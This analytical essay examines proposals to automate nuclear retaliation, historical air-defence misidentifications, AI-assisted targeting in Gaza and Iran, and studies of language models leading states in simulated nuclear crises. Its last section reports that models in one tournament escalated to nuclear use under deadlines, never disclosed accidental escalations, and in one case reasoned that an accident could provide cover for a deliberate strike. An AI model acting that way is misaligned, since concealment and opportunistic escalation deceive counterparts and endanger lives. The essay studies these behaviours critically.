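Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need its own automatic system, but one based on AI. They began with the shrinking warning time before an attack. Bombers took hours to arrive, but missiles had already cut the warning to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might hit six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and change course might give even less warning, and an enemy could open an attack by using them to destroy the command system.

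Lowther and McGiffin argue that deterrence works if an adversary thinks the United States will detect an attack and answer it. If the president cannot decide in time, or his order cannot get through, Russia or China may conclude that a first strike could succeed. They think the balance is already shifting this way.

They then consider three other options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept many American deaths and the possible loss of its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, but they call this antithetical to American values. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries' borders, giving them the same time pressure and a reason to negotiate, but a single refusal to negotiate would be enough to start a race for first-strike dominance.

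Under the remaining option, which uses AI, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, choose the fitting response from the approved list and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin stress that this differs greatly from Perimeter because "the system itself would determine the response".

| | Perimeter, on most recent accounts | Lowther and McGiffin's proposal |
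|---|---|---|
| Kind of machine | Fixed rules | AI |
| What sets it off | Explosions at home and loss of contact with leaders | The AI's assessment of an incoming attack |
| Who decides on the day | Officers in a bunker | The AI |
| Response | All remaining missiles | An option that the president approved in advance |

This difference makes the American proposal far more exposed to false alarms. Perimeter waits for explosions, whereas the AI would have to act while the missiles were still in the air, on the kind of evidence that caused false alarms between 1960 and 1983. It would therefore lose the main benefit Yarynich claimed for Perimeter, that leaders could wait to see whether a doubtful warning was true. Lowther and McGiffin do not say whether the president could veto the AI's decision, but with six minutes in total, a veto would be a weak safeguard.

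The paper is more cautious than its title. It concedes that AI's failures are numerous, that no system can learn nuclear war by repetition as a program learned the board game Go, and that AI may ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". It also says that its main concern is shrinking decision time, not whether the United States picks this particular remedy.

### The replies

A month later, O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the premise about warning time. He pointed out that Russia's new hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning, though its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities, but not the command centre in Nebraska, which is far inland. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a danger, but they have been one for decades. He thinks Russia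 wants these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as President Putin has also said.

The history of the false alarms supports O'Brien. Robert Gates's estimate that a president would have three to seven minutes to decide dates from the Cold War, so having only six minutes is not a new problem. But O'Brien has shown only that the problem is old, and the same evidence indicates that it is real.

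O'Brien answers that the United States always has ballistic-missile submarines at sea, which an enemy would still face after destroying Washington and every missile silo. Lowther and McGiffin would reply that surviving submarines are not enough if no order can reach them. This is the central point of disagreement, and O'Brien has cheaper remedies for it: mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft, and letters of last resort. British prime ministers write such letters, which are sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. Like the AI proposal, a letter lets a leader decide in advance, but a crew would have time to confirm that the government was gone because the submarine is hard to find.

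O'Brien also doubts that a machine could accurately assess what was happening. An adversary would feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, then attack the sensors and the networks connecting them during it. In Go, by contrast, both players can see every stone. An AI that reacted to ambiguous or missing data might start a war by mistake, but one that ignored such data might miss a real attack.

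O'Brien supports using AI in intelligence work. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a Soviet base that stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. Software might have done so in time. O'Brien wants AI to help people with decisions of this kind but never to make them, because nobody can hold a computer accountable.

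General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, took the same position. He told the Senate that AI would speed up decisions but stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, which quotes him, concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in a launch probably outweigh the benefits. Heritage is a conservative think tank, so doubts about automatic retaliation extend beyond opponents of nuclear weapons.

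Peter W. Singer, in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks the question will hardly arise, because an elected leader who proposed such a system would face a public outcry and probably lose office, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up important decisions. The claim about authoritarian leaders is plausible in ordinary times, but New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* observes that Perimeter is a counterexample. Authoritarian leaders built it to act without them because they feared dying before they could act.

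In "Salvific User Error" (*Survival*, 2026), Nathan Orlando defends human fallibility as a safeguard. As RTVI summarises it, he grants that a dead hand's great advantage is certainty, since it strikes even if part of the command system fails. But he argues that a purely rational approach to deterrence leads to disaster. Deterrence needs time, communication and the chance to reassess, and people's doubt, fear and caution provide these when the rules call for a launch.

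This describes Petrov well, but it leaves out the people whose fear pushes them towards launching. Some of Orlando's evidence against AI is also weak. He cites the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, and ChatGPT-4's inability to explain its reasoning, but that model dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current systems. His point about unfamiliar situations is stronger, for the reason Wiener gave in 1960.

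Unlike the other critics, Orlando concedes that the suspicion of automatic retaliation strengthens deterrence. Nobody can guarantee that every nuclear power will keep AI out of launch decisions, so attackers may always suspect that retaliation would come without human hesitation. He compares this effect to the "madman theory", in which a leader gains by seeming irrational. If he is right, a state could get some of the benefit of an automatic system without building one.

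### Whether people find automated threats more credible

The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have tested the commitment argument with survey experiments, first reported in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) and published in final form as *Delegating Destruction* (2026). They start from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve. Public threats and missiles on high alert work in a similar way, but a person still has to decide to launch, and launching would be close to suicide. A computer doesn't take that into account unless someone programs it to.

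Their scenario takes place in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO attacks his troops with missiles or aircraft. In one version Putin keeps the decision to launch, while in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

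Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to 800 members of the British public in September 2023 and to about 1,060 in February 2024. For the later survey, they dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. In both surveys, each person read only one version of the scenario. In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions in random order. The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

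| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No change (about 39% either way) |
| Support for NATO action | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the 2023 survey, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported military action. Automation did not make people see Russia as more threatening or want more military spending, probably because the invasion and the nuclear threat had already alarmed them.

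Automating the threat made the MPs less willing to act, but it did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. This fits poorly with the theory that automation makes people back down by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would make it easier to explain a retreat to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment did not test them. The effect was also only nine points among 117 people, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

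It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real leaders. A review of 162 paired experiments found that political elites generally respond to such treatments as the public does, which gives some support for using surveys. But most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision, and they were answering a questionnaire, with no allies calling them and no cities at risk. The scenario also concerns a threat made to protect a conquest, whereas Lowther and McGiffin propose automatic retaliation for a nuclear attack. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe even without automation, so automation may add less to its credibility.

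The survey differs most from a real crisis in that intelligence agencies confirm the system is automated. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and admit that a government would struggle to prove it had automated anything. It would not show its enemies the source code, in case they found a weakness. Other governments would know it had a reason to bluff, since a false claim might bring the advantage without the risk of an accident. Like Orlando, they think a reasonable suspicion may be enough to make a target hesitate, but their respondents read that the system was definitely switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states worried about such threats have forces that can survive a first strike, which would also give frightened leaders less reason to automate.

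## Air defence and AI targeting: approving at machine speed

The speed argument for automation is strongest in air defence. A president may have several minutes to consider an uncertain nuclear warning, but a warship's crew may have less than one, and if they wait too long a missile could hit the ship. In 1988 Iran could launch a Silkworm missile from its coast at a few minutes' notice, and the missile would reach a ship in seconds.

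Navies and armies therefore leave much of the work of tracking and classifying aircraft to computers. Crews using two of these systems, Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, have shot down aircraft by mistake, and official investigators reconstructed the events in detail. Both systems followed programmed rules and were not AI in the modern sense. Aegis displayed the aircraft's height correctly but crew members misreported it, while Patriot gave its operators wrong information that they believed.

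### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai and headed towards the ship. The flight had left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran also used for fighters. The Vincennes crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

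The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven minutes and five seconds between the first detection and the decision to fire. It drew on witnesses and on tapes from Aegis, which combines a long-range radar with computers and display screens. Standing guidance treated every aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor checking for identification signals picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used. The code came through only once. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the sailor had to adjust the range of his equipment by hand and had set it to the airfield. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label.

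Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, while also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles, but he held off because the ship had not detected the radar signals that would help confirm it was a fighter. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was losing height and gaining speed. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

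The tapes show that the airliner was climbing steadily and had passed 13,000 feet. The petty officer's console would have shown this, as would that of the officer advising Rogers on air defence. That officer passed the reports on without checking them. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", by which he meant colleagues he had found reliable. Medical experts suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is sure an attack is under way misperceives readings that don't fit.

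The commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, since the aircraft could also have attacked from its true height. Both men were judging their own forces, and the investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorder, but the finding about altitude is more credible because it contradicted the Navy's own account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe himself had first told the public that the plane was diving.

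The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew. Crist promised to correct the guidance about aircraft from Iran. Crowe asked the Navy to look into showing on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so a captain would not have to rely on someone calling it out.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot batteries fire interceptors at missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they were used to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, they engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriot crews also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

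The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The system queried the aircraft's identification transponder and received no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

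The British inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure without a cockpit warning. The battery could not use a second set of identification codes because nobody had loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

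US Central Command's own inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In April, Patriot crews mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A military investigation traced the error partly to operators at two batteries, Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

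These shootdowns prompted one of the fullest studies of automation bias in combat. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, was worried about his operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how it had arisen. Hawley (2007) gives the findings in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. The developers did not fully fix the fault, and warnings about it did not reach the training courses, so crews still believed the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Over 25 years, automation had turned the operators into supervisors of a machine, but they still trained mainly by repeating set drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

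Hawley's team used documents, interviews and observation of training rather than a controlled experiment, so they could not measure how much of the error came from automation bias. The Tornado's silent transponder would also have worried a crew that was sceptical of the system. But the team's explanation fits the finding of the Army's board of inquiry, which considered Patriot too deadly for crews with such limited training.

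The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, repairs to the identification system, and more control for operators. The Army rewrote the software and tested a larger command post with a better view of the airspace, because it had decided that two people in a van were no longer enough. Hawley found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. He partly blamed poor training of the crews who took part.

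### What the two failures are evidence for

In the Vincennes case, the radar data were accurate and frightened people overrode them without noticing. If someone had read the altitude off a console, Rogers would have had one less reason to fire. This is evidence in favour of the machine, but it does not show that Aegis should have made the decision. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. A program applying the rules of the day would have registered an aircraft that was assumed to be hostile, had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and was ignoring warnings. It might well have fired too, possibly at 20 miles, a range at which Rogers held his fire.

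In the Patriot case the machine made the original mistake, and a person with more time and a wider view would have had a good chance of catching it. Crews also had a statistical reason for doubt. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to one in 20,500 of the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew during the 30 days of major combat, but they made up 18 percent of American engagements, because American batteries fired on only 11 targets. As with the nuclear alarms, a small error rate produces a large share of errors when real attacks are rare. None of the nine real targets was an anti-radiation missile, and the only supposed one that an American crew engaged was a Tornado.

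The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, when most of the fast objects on the screen are hostile and a crew that stops to check each one may be overwhelmed. The procedure was poorly suited to Iraq because friendly aircraft there vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

It is unclear whether the Patriot crew alone could have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The two may have measured from different moments. In a minute, the crew could have waited for the flight path to change or radioed the neighbouring battery. In ten seconds, they could have done little except believe or ignore the display, and ignoring a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them.

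Another such mistake came in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Hours earlier, its strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic, and also reports a near miss.

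### Lavender and the 20-second approval

People defending against an incoming missile have to act before it hits. An army choosing what to bomb can usually decide how long to take, but AI can now propose targets much faster than people can examine them.

Israel has reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to select bombing targets in Gaza. The best-known descriptions of its use come from unnamed intelligence officers. Hill and Gerras (2024) quote two of them. One said that because of the system "the targets never end" and another 36,000 are always waiting. The other recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, getting through dozens a day, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

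The Israeli military disputed such accounts in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have no records comparable to the Vincennes data tapes to check either side's account. The officers' statements are therefore allegations, though they are fairly specific and come from people who say they did the work.

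Taking the two officers' figures together gives a sense of what proper review would cost. The table assumes an eight-hour working day.

| Time per target | Hours to review 36,000 targets | Working days for one officer | Officers needed to finish in 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 200 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 150 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 750 | 30 |

An army could find 30 officers to do six thousand hours of work in five weeks. Ten minutes may not be enough to establish who someone is and who else is nearby, but an officer can at least look at the evidence in that time.

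If "dozens" in the second officer's account means about 48 targets a day, reviewing them at 20 seconds each took 16 minutes. At ten minutes each, the reviews would have filled an eight-hour day. On these figures, a shortage of time does not fully explain the 20 seconds, though the officer may have had other duties or commanders may have wanted the list by morning. Habit, pressure from above or trust in the machine may explain more of the haste.

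### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 2,000 in roughly the first week. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. That averages about 430 a day.

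Officially, AI plays a modest part in this. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, told Manson that AI did the initial screening of incoming data, freeing analysts for verification and higher-level analysis. He said the military used its AI tools "to assist human experts in a rigorous process", and declined to name them. Scharre and Depp (2026), writing about AI and nuclear stability, also describe AI as supporting intelligence analysis and planning.

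Press reports that rely on unnamed sources go further. Manson's sources said that the military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, and that Anthropic's language model Claude had become central to the operations even as Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over limits on its use. Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines satellite images, sensor data and information on troop positions, compares the weapons available for a strike, and gives a commander options. The Bulgarian site Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which summarises American newspaper reports, says that Claude recommended targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. It adds that about 20 people could do in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. This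 second-hand account describes a much larger role than "initial screening".

In all of these accounts people still approved the strikes, but it is unclear from any of them how long they spent on each one. The pace of bombing is a poor guide, because planners may have chosen many of the first day's targets well before the war. Even without preparation, seven people working round the clock could have spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a day, a total of 167 hours. So the approvals may have been careful or a formality. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

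The worst known mistake of the campaign was a strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, which killed more than 165 people, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. According to Money.bg, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school, and people familiar with the findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images showed that the building had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017.

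Some critics connect the strike with automation. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*) that it had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). It is not established whether AI helped select the school, and old coordinates can mislead a human planner just as easily. But an analyst who compared the coordinates with a recent image would have had a good chance of noticing the error, so it matters whether anyone had the time and the duty to make that comparison. A former Pentagon official said that the administration had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian casualties. If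 so, part of the problem was a shortage of people to check targets, which faster software can hide but does not cause.

### Hill and Gerras on the illusion of control

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect careful human approval to break down in any fast, intense war. They made this prediction in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay for the college's online journal. One copy is dated 9 September 2026, but the essay was online by 21 December 2024, more than a year before the war with Iran. It quotes accounts of Lavender that first appeared in April 2024.

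The title comes from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates passing on a conveyor belt. The belt speeds up, and the women fall behind and hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, concludes that the women are keeping up, and has the belt run faster.

Hill and Gerras doubt American policy's assumption that people and machines working together will do better than either alone. They argue that sensors, drones and AI will require more decisions than people can make, and that each delay will leave later decisions more out of date. They expect officers to improvise, because colleagues who could help would be just as busy and giving up goes against military culture.

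One improvisation is to approve a whole group of recommendations without examining each. The officer is then on the loop, even if the military still claims to have a human in the loop. Officers may also defer to the machine, as the one with 20 seconds per target did. Or they may change the system's settings without permission, for instance to show them less information or to let it handle more cases alone. Each of these clears the queue for the moment. But military systems depend closely on one another, so a small change at one desk can cause failures elsewhere, and commanders may not find out because the queue looks fine.

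Hill and Gerras conclude that AI able to kill without human intervention is "probably inevitable". They add that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person who relies on an AI adviser. In support, they cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants to be less human, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. The study was about hiring and its findings may not apply to bombing targets, but if they do, a machine-made target list could make the people who review it less compassionate towards those on it.

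Most of the essay is reasoning about psychology, with little evidence from combat. The older cases partly support it. Patriot crews did defer to their machine. On the Vincennes, Rogers had full authority to rearrange his team, and before the battle he moved his best air-defence officer beside him and gave that officer's usual post to a less experienced one. Crist thought this had removed a double check. But overload cannot explain the Patriot crews' deference, since up to 40 American batteries faced nine missiles in a month. Those crews deferred because the Army had trained them to, so a shorter queue alone would not have made them sceptical.

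### Slowing the system or limiting its targets

Hill and Gerras are right that a person who gives an approval every 20 seconds is not much of a safeguard. Whether to remove that person depends on whether anyone can slow the machine, and they assume nobody can. That is true when the target is a missile in flight, but much less so when it is an airfield or a building, which will normally still be there ten minutes later.

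An army could limit its software to proposing only as many targets as its staff can review. At ten minutes per target, one reviewer can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, and 20 reviewers can handle 960, almost as many as American forces struck on the first day of the Iran campaign. Reviewers would also need training in when to question the software's recommendations, a skill that the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) says analysts still need.

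Soldiers may die if targeting slows down, because a mobile launcher can fire or drive away while an analyst is checking it. The risk would be greatest against an equally automated enemy, the kind Hill and Gerras have in mind. Against a weaker one, speed may be worth less than it seems. O'Connor reported that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war is not enough to prove that slower bombing would have achieved as much, but it is evidence against the assumption that striking more targets a day brings victory closer.

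When there really is no time, people can still decide beforehand what a machine may attack. The British inquiry's tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles and the Defense Science Board's safe corridors would both have been limits of this kind. A fixed rule could also bar bombing any target without a recent image. If the press accounts of Minab are correct, such a rule might have stopped the strike, whether a person or an AI had put the school on the target list.

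Limits can also protect an attacker. In 1988 civilian air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf. A ban on firing into them would have saved Flight 655, but it would also have given Iranian fighters a safe approach to American ships. Crowe noted that an attacker might choose a corridor for that reason. A navy that adopted the ban would have had to accept some risk to its sailors to protect passengers.

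Removing the human approver would not have corrected any of these errors. A Patriot battery with no crew would also have fired on the Tornado, probably sooner. An AI designed to spare civilians would still have targeted the school in Minab if its data listed the building as part of a military base and nothing made it recheck.

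## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

The computers in the earlier cases tracked missiles, labelled aircraft or proposed targets. A language model can also choose whether to back down, threaten or strike, as a head of state must, and give reasons for its choice. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of their nuclear weapons. But models may still shape the assessments and options that reach those people, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Researchers cannot test this in a real crisis, so they simulate crises in which models lead invented countries or advise real ones, and record the models' choices.

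Two studies from 2024 began this line of work. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues, tested five models. In each simulation, one model ran eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. The worst escalation came from a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training on human ratings of its answers. The other 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

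### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, designed a longer and more realistic contest between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each model led a state 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and far more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

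On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models were given descriptions of these options but not the numbers that ranked them.

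The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, including announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that side was told that the change was accidental.

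### Frequent nuclear use and no concessions

The table shows how far each model escalated. Tactical weapons are aimed at military targets in the theatre of war, while a strategic attack would hit the enemy's cities.

| Highest step reached, as a share of the 14 times each model led a state | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
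| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical threshold in 95 percent of the games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported this as the models using nuclear weapons, while King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes it as the models threatening nuclear strikes, which is a much milder claim. Some of the confusion comes from Payne's scale, which counts every step from a tactical strike upwards as nuclear use, although two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before either side had fired a nuclear weapon, so the percentages may slightly overstate actual use.

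Nuclear use was also less routine than counting by game suggests. The two sides made 616 choices, excluding final turns, and by Payne's count 28 of these, or about 5 percent, reached the tactical threshold, though one such choice is enough to start a nuclear war. The strikes rarely worked as threats, since opponents de-escalated afterwards in only 14 to 18 percent of cases, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses.

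No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The mildest option the models chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

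The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. A concession lost territory unless the opponent conceded as much, and its only possible benefit was that the opponent might ease off later. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the leader was told that allies would defect if he appeared weak, and in another, that backing down would set off challenges around the world. A model that acted on these rules and warnings had little reason to concede. This makes the result less puzzling but not altogether reassuring, because real leaders in a crisis often hear the same advice.

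### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead on territory at the deadline won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one game out of six and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of the six with deadlines.

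In one game, the two sides were competing for mineral deposits that would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

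If real models behave this way, ordinary safety tests could be badly misleading. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it overly cautious. People who favor automated decisions because machines are faster would put them in charge when time is running out.

If deadlines had no effect, a split as uneven as one in six against eight in eight would occur by chance less than one time in 100. But deadlines may not explain the difference, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the models were warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that the leader's regime faced destruction and that all options had to be considered, despite the taboo on nuclear weapons. None of the open-ended scenarios used language this strong.

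Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories. He reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival depended on striking first. This supports his view that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

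The way the games ended may also have encouraged late strikes, because a state that used a nuclear weapon on the last turn could not suffer retaliation. GPT-5.2's reasoning in the contest over minerals did mention the danger of retaliation, so the model may not have been exploiting this gap in the rules, but the rules still made a last-turn strike less risky than a real one would be.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 is usually restrained because people rewarded helpful and harmless answers during its training. In his view, this training sets a high threshold for violence, but the model can still cross it when it faces certain defeat. The less trained GPT-4 in the 2024 study behaved in a way that fits this explanation. However, Payne could not see how OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2, and he says he cannot prove the explanation.

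### Accidental nuclear war

A state launched a full nuclear war three times. Gemini did so deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had been told to fear a first strike. The other two launches were accidents involving GPT-5.2, which never chose full nuclear war. It issued a final warning in one game and ordered several tactical strikes in the other, which it called "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned both choices into attacks on the enemy's capital and population centres.

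Payne explains this in his text, though he wrongly says in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that his totals still count these accidents as the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the 14 percent in the table should be zero if it is read as a measure of what GPT-5.2 chose.

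The accidents still show the danger of escalating so far. The final warning is only one step below full nuclear war, so any accident at that point meant war. Leaders who go that far to frighten an enemy are relying on there being no accident.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The program told the affected model what had happened and prompted it to consider informing its opponent, but no model ever disclosed an accident. Opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression, and some models looked for an advantage in them. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. The Cold War officers who caught false alarms could check a warning against other sensors, but the models had no similar way to check whether an opponent's escalation was intentional.

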